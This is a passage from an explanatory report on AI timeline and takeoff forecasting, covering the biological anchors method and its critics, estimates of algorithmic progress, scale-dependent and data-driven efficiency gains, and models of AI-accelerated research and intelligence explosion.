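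Epoch AI removed compute levels that developers had already reached, then combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to get dates. Convergence Analysis reports a resulting 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Epoch describes the model as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict.

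One clear advantage of the Direct Approach over biological anchors is that researchers can test it before AGI arrives. They can measure how much text a judge needs to identify today's models and compare the result with the formula's prediction. Biological anchors produce a forecast only for the final system, so researchers can't check them in the same way beforehand.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Cotra in 2021 with an essay on biology-inspired timelines, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the brain's use of computation doesn't constrain how engineers will build AI. A brain and a machine can do the same job so differently that the compute one uses is no guide to how much the other needs. For example, by Cotra's estimate a person who spends a minute multiplying two large numbers uses more than 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, while a computer needs only a few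 operations.

He also thought that new paradigms matter more than gradual efficiency gains. Cotra assumes that requirements halve every two to three years, which leaves little room for an invention that cuts them a millionfold at once. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) presents the dispute as a dialogue in which Yudkowsky predicts that, two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. Cotra's side replies that her method doesn't keep pushing the date back, since forecasters using it in earlier years would also have arrived at about 2050. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) Alexander accepts that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

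Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) argues that most of the criticism targets assumptions about how developers will build transformative AI that the Biological Anchors report explicitly does not make. The anchors estimate how much compute training would take, so a successful training run of about the right size would support one of them whatever its design. Someone who expects a method that needs far less compute can shift probability towards the low end, and someone who thinks present methods will never work can assign more probability to none of the anchors being right.

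A review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines* takes this defence further. It argues that even a forecaster who thinks data is the real bottleneck can use the framework, by raising the compute requirement and then lowering it as data collection improves. This is possible, but R then has to represent every obstacle to AGI. If nobody knows how to create the right training environment, for instance, a larger computer won't solve the problem, and an estimate in FLOP hides what the forecaster is unsure about.

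Yudkowsky's objection therefore seriously weakens any central date that rests on the anchors, but it does less to weaken the claim that very large amounts of compute would probably be enough. If Cotra's estimate is right, the brain shows that a physical system can be generally intelligent at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, but not how much compute it would take to find such a system by training.

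### Barnett's objection

A year before the Direct Approach, Barnett had criticised Cotra's report for a different reason in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022). Her combined distribution gives significant probability to requirements from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>50</sup> FLOP. Before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and a distribution that wide gave him little reason to change his mind. He did accept it as evidence against timelines of several centuries, such as Robin Hanson's.

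Barnett thought even this distribution understated the uncertainty. Cotra used single best guesses for future prices, algorithmic progress and spending, so her final forecast did not include uncertainty about those trends. Barnett also thought her price trend was too optimistic. The price of computing had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, not every 2.5, and he gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too early.

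One commenter replied that extra uncertainty should make early dates more likely as well as late ones. Another comment was that specialised AI chips might improve faster than computing in general. The evidence now favours Cotra on the second point, at least for the short term, since Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, doubling every 21 months.

The worked example shows that the first reply is weaker than it sounds. Doubling the standard deviation to six orders of magnitude raises the chance of AGI by 2030 under slow growth from 25% to 37%. But the wider distribution also has more probability below 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a range ruled out by the absence of AGI so far. Excluding that range lowers the chance to 16%, slightly less than the 18% that the original distribution gives after the same correction.

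Uncertainty about how fast effective compute grows mainly affects the later dates. In the corrected example, if effective compute grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 31%, and the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2040 is about 2%. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 order of magnitude a year, the chance of AGI by 2030 is still 31%, but the chance of no AGI by 2040 rises to about 9%. So Barnett was right that single best guesses can make a forecast look too certain, especially about the latest plausible date.

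Barnett and Besiroglu cite as a weakness that Cotra's estimate spans 20 orders of magnitude, but their own Direct Approach has a similarly broad range. Its inputs are easier to measure, so the range could narrow in future.

### Karnofsky's answer: bounds instead of dates

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the report useful. He concedes that the method treats compute as the only major obstacle and assumes a crude form of trial-and-error training that developers probably won't use. He contrasts it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. The anchors leave out factors that will almost certainly matter, so they can't identify the most likely year.

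He used them to limit which probabilities a reasonable person could hold:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

The argument for 2060 is that, on Cotra's projections, developers will by then be able to afford almost any training run that seems necessary, including runs with models ten times the size of the brain and tasks that take enormous computation to attempt once. They will also have had 40 years to collect data and improve their methods. Anyone who still puts the chance of transformative AI by 2060 below 25% has to explain what else would hold it back. By 2100, on the same projections, developers could afford to repeat all the computation of evolution.

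By 2036, training would be affordable under the shorter horizons but not the longer ones, and developers would have much less time to solve other problems. Karnofsky therefore considered early arrival a realistic possibility, but not one to expect by default.

Barnett objected that the later bounds depend on fast growth as well as on the anchors. When Cotra tested more conservative assumptions, compute did not come close to the evolution anchor by 2100. This dependence on growth is a weakness, because a bound for 2100 needs growth to continue for decades, and limits on money, power and chip production make it impossible to sustain the present pace that long. The bound for 2060 is safer because it doesn't require enough compute to repeat evolution.

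Karnofsky wanted to know how seriously to take the possibility of transformative AI this century, and broad ranges are enough for that. They are much less useful to someone planning for the next decade, because forecasters with medians of 2037 and 2090 could both stay within every range in his table.

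## Algorithmic progress: getting more from the same compute

Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given ability every two to three years. Most later estimates of the rate of progress are much higher, but they range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. They differ partly because they measure different things and partly because the data are poor.

To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers track how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of ability. Suppose one model reaches a certain score with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and, two years later, another reaches it with 10<sup>23</sup>. Training has become ten times as efficient, a gain of about 3.2 times per year. Multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gain gives effective compute. Better training data also contributes to the gain, so the name "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading.

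OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, roughly breaks the saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code better suited to the chips, and 8 from better data.

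Only some of these gains belong in effective compute. Cheaper hardware lets a developer buy more FLOP, and better-tuned code mostly raises utilisation, so a projection of physical compute already includes both. The remaining gains multiply to 5 × 8 = 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Multiplying the growth in physical compute by the full 600-fold gain would count the hardware and code gains twice.

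The essay's writer, who has never trained a language model, guesses that laboratories' own estimates include some of this double counting. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. That would compound to 16,000-fold in seven years, though he may have meant only the current rate. For example, if a laboratory's utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, and its engineers bring it back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5-fold gain, while an outsider sees only more chips at the usual utilisation.

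### Separating compute from time

Forecasters most often cite the estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared language models released between 2012 and 2023. Their data covered 103 transformers, the kind of network nearly all language models have used since its invention in 2017, and 127 models of older kinds. They found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

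Algorithmic progress is hard to estimate because developers have improved their methods and increased training compute at the same time. If every frontier model has both better methods and more compute than the last, researchers can credit its higher score to either one.

They also have to assume something about how methods spread between laboratories. The 2024 analysis assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The Epoch newsletter's writer, who worked on the 2024 analysis, calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

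Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for data that would separate the two causes. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single score, the method behind the ECI. They then assumed that

S = k ln C + b

where S is a model's score, C is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods. If compute grows by a factor G in a year, the score rises by

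ΔS = k ln G + Δb

and the improvement in methods is worth as much as multiplying compute by e<sup>Δb/k</sup>.

Scores at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, but the scores alone cannot determine how much of that rise came from compute and how much from better methods. If compute grew fivefold a year and k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.32 of the rise and methods for 0.23, a threefold gain in efficiency. If k is 0.12, methods account for 0.36, and the gain is about 20-fold. If k is 0.34, compute accounts for the whole rise and methods have not improved.

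To find k, Ho and colleagues used Llama, a series of openly released models from Meta. The models in each generation differ in size but share methods and data, so differences in their scores should come from compute. The first two generations gave values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies a 20-fold yearly gain. The average implies a gain of about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to 50-fold.

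That range reflects the limited evidence about k, which comes from just 12 models. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no good reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of those with the best scores, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

The rise from threefold to sixfold may not mean that progress has doubled in speed, because the older estimate covers pretraining alone, while benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and other later training. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training combined, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. As a check, it compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute, which scored substantially higher on the MMLU exam. The difference implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

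### Catching up with a model that already exists

The highest estimates describe how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, the paper identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with more models was 57-fold.

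For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier and used about ten times as much training compute. If that pace held for a year, compute efficiency would improve about 40-fold.

Catching up takes less compute than leading because existing models can help train new ones. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute Google had already used to train BERT. Developers who are catching up also know that a result is possible, and may know how the leader achieved it.

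In the discussion below the analysis, one reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so any later model would look efficient beside them. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45 on the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with much less compute, although nobody had made a discovery that large in a week. The line for that level implied an absurd gain of 30,000-fold a year.

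*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reran the calculation without either model. The average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median is therefore the safer figure. It may still be too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and because reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which the analysis doesn't count. Ho and colleagues used a similar method in an appendix and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The catch-up analysis gives a personal estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

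Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute a model needs to answer questions at a given level of quality. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates this improvement at about threefold a year. The estimate is based on the falling prices of openly released models, which anyone can offer to run, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It resembles the 2024 figure for pretraining only by coincidence, since that figure measures progress in training. Distillation probably explains most of the improvement, because small models get better whenever developers can train them on the output of a better large model.

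The table shows how each estimate of training efficiency would affect the example forecast at the start of the report, in which a developer goes from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP of effective compute while physical compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years to reach 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, pretraining | 2.8× | 3.5 |
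| Ho and colleagues, frontier models | 6× | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10× | 2.4 |
| Catch-up, median | 16× | 2.1 |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 57× | 1.6 |

The last two rows show what happens if a forecaster uses a catch-up rate by mistake. The first AGI will have no earlier AGI to learn from, so a rate that depends on copying a better model doesn't apply to it. Catch-up rates are useful for forecasting how soon other developers could follow.

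### Gains that appear only at scale

All of these estimates treat an improvement as a fixed multiplier, the same for small and large training runs. But some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design where a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, saves 10% in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP four times as efficient.

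In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) came to this idea while looking for the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for techniques they had not tested, the total at this scale was below 100-fold.

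They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas the improvements to transformers since 2017 improved efficiency by about the same factor at every size.

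Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the compute they give for notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data adds 3.7-fold, because following Kaplan's mistaken advice lost more efficiency as models grew. Everything else adds 2.6-fold. The total gain is roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

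A researcher who measures progress from an old starting point can therefore mistake one invention for many, because a single new algorithm's advantage over the old one grows with compute, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how this would affect a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

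This matters a great deal if compute growth slows. In the illustrative forecast, suppose methods improve threefold a year while physical compute grows fivefold. If the threefold gain comes from new discoveries that work at any scale, it continues when compute slows down. If it comes entirely from scale, it slows down too:

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Years to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP if gains work at any scale | Years if gains depend entirely on scale |
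|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2× | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| None | 8.4 | Never |

Whitfill and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different argument. In their model, slower spending on experiments slows discovery. Davidson thinks scale dependence is only a small obstacle to a software-only intelligence explosion, because companies probably measure their progress against recent methods.

The evidence for scale dependence is good at small scales but weak at large ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the figures for 2023 rest on an extrapolation of about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar effort might have made LSTMs scale better. When the team changed the gap between the two curves' slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted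 for most of the gain, but that test doesn't show whether the curves stay straight.

### Better data or better models

DeepSeek-V3 was released almost six years after GPT-2 but has a broadly similar design. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 almost a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Scale dependence could account for part of this gain and better training data for another part, but Gundlach and colleagues did not run any experiments on data.

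Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured algorithmic progress directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe and a public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differed in network design and training settings. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection for which a trained classifier chose the most useful pages. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP for each model.

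Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, because the models had learned from different texts and their losses could not be compared fairly. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so a new dataset helped old recipes about as much as new ones. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

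Together the gains come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than any estimate in the first table, but close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues found by a completely different method. Both studies leave out reinforcement learning and whatever laboratories keep secret, which may explain much of the gap between their rates and those in the table.

The experiment probably understates how much better model design helps at the frontier. Many design changes make large runs possible, by keeping training stable or keeping the chips from running out of memory, but save no compute in small runs. A test at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a ten-millionth of the largest runs, can't detect these benefits. The experiment may also overstate the value of better data. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model may do better with a huge, less selective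 collection, because strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to train on the same pages many times.

If data has been the main source of progress in pretraining, that progress may run out, because developers can filter the existing web only so far. Patel and Han did not test artificial text, which laboratories already use widely, but they had no particular reason to think it would fail. They also relayed Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI systems could speed up work on data, because a researcher can test a change to the data by training on it and measuring the result.

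### What compute is necessary for

In December 2026, in the article that compared loss with capability scores, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in ability in recent years. He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

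Some of the leading models of 2026 therefore used less than a fifth of the estimated compute behind Grok 4, a model from the year before. If algorithmic progress yields a sixfold gain a year, a forecaster should expect about this result, because a year of progress would more than make up for a fivefold difference in compute. This shows that a model can advance the frontier without being the largest training run of its time, though an upper limit that applies to most of a company's models is too imprecise for calculating a rate of progress.

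Algorithmic progress seems to have become more important relative to compute growth. From 2012 to 2023, training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by a little over four, so better methods supplied less than 40% of the growth in effective compute. In the 2025 figures from Ho and colleagues, better methods account for 0.30 of the 0.55 yearly rise in frontier scores, or slightly more than half. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to better methods. The earliest figure covers only pretraining, so part of the increase comes from counting reinforcement learning as an improvement in methods.

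Kaplan's disclosure also makes scale dependence a less convincing explanation for the most recent progress, because an algorithm whose value grows with scale can't produce much improvement among models of the same scale. Epoch AI made the same point about earlier models, which had improved without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely explanation. The two scale-dependent changes could still account for most of the gains up to 2023, the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

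Given this evidence, the claim that compute is necessary for advanced AI has to be more specific, because the amount needed to match an existing model's ability falls very quickly. At the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, an ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reach would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP two years later. backslashN sees this as bad news for proposed agreements to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because developers may soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

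The first developer to reach a new ability needs much more compute than those who match it later, but the amount depends on the methods available at the time. AGI therefore has no fixed requirement in FLOP. A forecaster can say at most that it requires a certain amount of compute with certain methods, and that this amount falls by some factor each year. On present evidence, that factor is most plausibly between 2 and 10, which over five years gives a reduction of between 32-fold and 100,000-fold.

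Developers also need compute to find the better methods. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with small final training runs, because much of a laboratory's compute goes into experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a simple model of this, due to Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (R&D compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

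R&D compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments. In this model, a laboratory that kept its staff but lost half of its R&D compute would make progress 27% more slowly. The model's exponents are rough, but losing compute would slow progress because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Scale-dependent improvements increase this need, since they may look useless or even harmful until someone tries them in a large run.

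A finished model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for these experiments or for any larger models that produced its training data. So if a leading model was trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a forecaster can't conclude that a laboratory with only that much compute could have built it.

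## From timeline to takeoff: AI that speeds up AI research

The calculations so far mostly assume a steady yearly gain from algorithmic progress. But AI now does part of the research behind that gain, so effective compute could grow faster as AGI approaches. The speed of takeoff depends largely on how much faster it grows.

A date for AGI doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and reaches the AGI threshold in 2035. If AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work needs a ten-thousandth of that compute, it arrives in 2031 and takeoff lasts four years. If it needs a tenth, it arrives in 2034 and takeoff lasts one year. To estimate the length of takeoff, a forecaster has to know how far apart the two compute levels are and how fast developers will get from one to the other.

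### Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated both quantities by extending Cotra's biological anchors. He defines takeoff as beginning when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, measured by their economic value in 2020, and ending when it could readily take over all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the change and could make it within a year. Workers earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year.

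Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could automate 20% of tasks, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which suggests that a modest increase can bring a large gain in ability. But AI's ability relative to humans varies widely between tasks, so it could automate the easiest fifth long before the rest.

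Developers cross this gap by improving three things, which multiply together:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson first calculated how fast takeoff would be if AI did nothing to speed it up. Effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers could still devote a rising share of the world's chips to the largest training run, and by 0.4 a year after that. At an average of 0.5, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

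He then added feedback in his Full Takeoff Model. As AI takes over tasks in software research, methods improve faster, and as it takes over tasks in hardware research, a dollar buys more FLOP. AI also raises GDP, so more money is available for training. All three effects increase effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks.

| Version of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no AI help | 8 years |
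| Full model, no AI help | 12 years |
| Full model with AI help, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Full model with AI help, median over many inputs | 3 years |

Without AI help, the full model gives a slower takeoff than the simple calculation because it includes more bottlenecks. Adding feedback shortens takeoff from 12 years to five. For the last row, Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. He excluded impossible combinations, such as an AGI that is easy to train but far beyond AI at the 20% mark, which makes the typical gap smaller. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

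Davidson's personal forecast had the same three-year median but a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He widened it because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and delays in deploying AI.

The date of AGI and the speed of takeoff are related, though the date doesn't determine the speed. If AGI needs only 100 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, and today's AI is still short of the 20% mark, the gap between that mark and AGI must be less than 100-fold. Developers could also cross much of it by using a larger share of the world's chips. So in Davidson's model, if AGI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is faster. But for a given AGI threshold, a wider gap means AGI should arrive sooner, because AI starts helping with research at a lower level of effective compute.

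With Cotra's distribution of training requirements, the model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than the anchors alone. It inherits her assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and it doesn't account for a shortage of training data. Its initial growth rate was also slow by recent standards. At the 15-fold yearly growth in the report's opening example, effective compute would rise by four orders of magnitude in 3.4 years without help from AI.

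### GATE and the AI Futures Model

Epoch AI's GATE keeps Davidson's approach. It takes the training requirement from biological anchors, divides software and hardware research into tasks, and calculates how much progress speeds up as AI automates them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median inputs, and that Davidson's own model gives earlier dates when rerun with newer data.

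The AI Futures Project made bigger changes in its own model, released in December 2025, which no longer relies on the brain. Its forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons for coding tasks and judge what horizon an AI would need to replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. That horizon determines the effective compute required for the first milestone, an "automated coder". The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace the human researchers as well.

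To get from one milestone to the other, AI has to acquire research taste, the skill of choosing good directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a laboratory run experiments faster, but the laboratory soon runs short of compute for them. Better taste yields more progress from each experiment. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of ability quicker than the last. In others, the acceleration fades until the laboratory gets more compute.

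With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would follow the automated coder within one year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates were 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

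The group has revised its dates often. Its December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's effect on research. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one.

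That second change exposes a weakness in the method, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added an estimate based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's programmers. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. For example, if that quantity starts at 0.5 and doubles every six months, the uplift rises from 1.5 to 2, 3, 5 and then 9 over two years. They prefer this method to time horizons, though it needs accurate measurements of uplift, which are scarce.

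### When self-improvement accelerates

All these models include a version of the same equation for how research improves algorithmic efficiency, A:

growth rate of A ∝ (research effort)<sup>p</sup> × A<sup>−q</sup>

Here p is the return to research effort, and q measures how fast ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling A lets those chips do twice as much research, effort is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

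growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>p−q</sup>

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>p−q</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>−(p−q)</sup> times as long. The table shows the result for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) if the first takes six months and q = 1.

| Return to effort, p | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
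| 1.0 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 39 months | 15 years |

If p is greater than q, progress accelerates with no new hardware, which is a software-only intelligence explosion. With p = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years. No real process can do that, so the equation can apply only until efficiency nears its limit. If p is less than q, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

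Forecasters can estimate which case applies from past research. Davidson uses the ratio

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

When both rates are steady, growth in effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals p/q. The threshold for an explosion is therefore r = 1. Whitfill and colleagues used the same ratio, which they call λ/β, to calculate how much a compute slowdown would delay progress.

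Measuring r requires two numbers, and both are poor. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about twofold to tenfold even without the catch-up figures. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how fast research inputs have grown, but total spending on compute offers a rough substitute. It has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic, from $433 million in 2023, and threefold at OpenAI, as You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports. Combining these rates with the efficiency estimates gives the following values of r:

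| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if inputs grow 3× a year | r if inputs grow 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 2.8× (pretraining, 2012–2023) | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.10 | 1.66 |

Half of these values are above 1 and half are below. The two lower efficiency figures also cover earlier years, when inputs may have grown at a different rate, and the spending figures include the cost of serving customers. So past data are compatible with an explosion but don't show that one is likely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes experts who disagree wildly about this. Some expect several years of progress in one year, while others expect the growing difficulty of research or a shortage of compute to prevent it.

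Scale-dependent algorithms probably make these estimates of r too high. During a software-only explosion, a laboratory couldn't keep increasing its training compute, so it would miss the part of each gain that appears only in larger runs. Davidson uses invented numbers to show how a company could correct for this. Suppose a model trained in 2026 with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with 2025 methods. The efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the amount it used in 2025, and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match it, so the gain that matters for an explosion is 2.5-fold.

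Davidson considers this correction small. In his example it lowers r by about a quarter, which would leave an estimate of 1.6 above the threshold but bring an estimate of 1.2 below it. Whether forecasters can ignore the correction therefore depends on the true value of r, which they are trying to find out.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers, like human ones, need compute to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's formula, where labour has an exponent of 0.55 and R&D compute one of 0.45, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.46. A laboratory would need 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace with the same R&D compute.

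The bottleneck also makes an explosion harder to reach. If R&D compute stays fixed and labour grows in proportion to A, total effort grows only as A<sup>0.55</sup>. Doublings then get shorter only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and only one value in the table above is that high. But more efficient methods produce cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them. If labour grew as the square of A, total effort would grow as A<sup>1.1</sup>, which would more than make up for the fixed compute. This is also why research taste matters so much in the AI Futures Model.

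Greenblatt's formula may also be too generous to labour, because it lets extra labour make up for missing compute without limit. Economists have a more general formula, of a kind that Davidson used in the Full Takeoff Model:

progress = (0.55 × L<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.45 × K<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

L is labour and K is R&D compute, both relative to their present levels. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. At values close to zero the formula is the same as Greenblatt's, and at negative values it has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break. With compute held fixed, the speed of progress would be:

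| Ease of replacement | 2× labour | 10× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ close to 0 | 1.46× | 3.5× | No ceiling |
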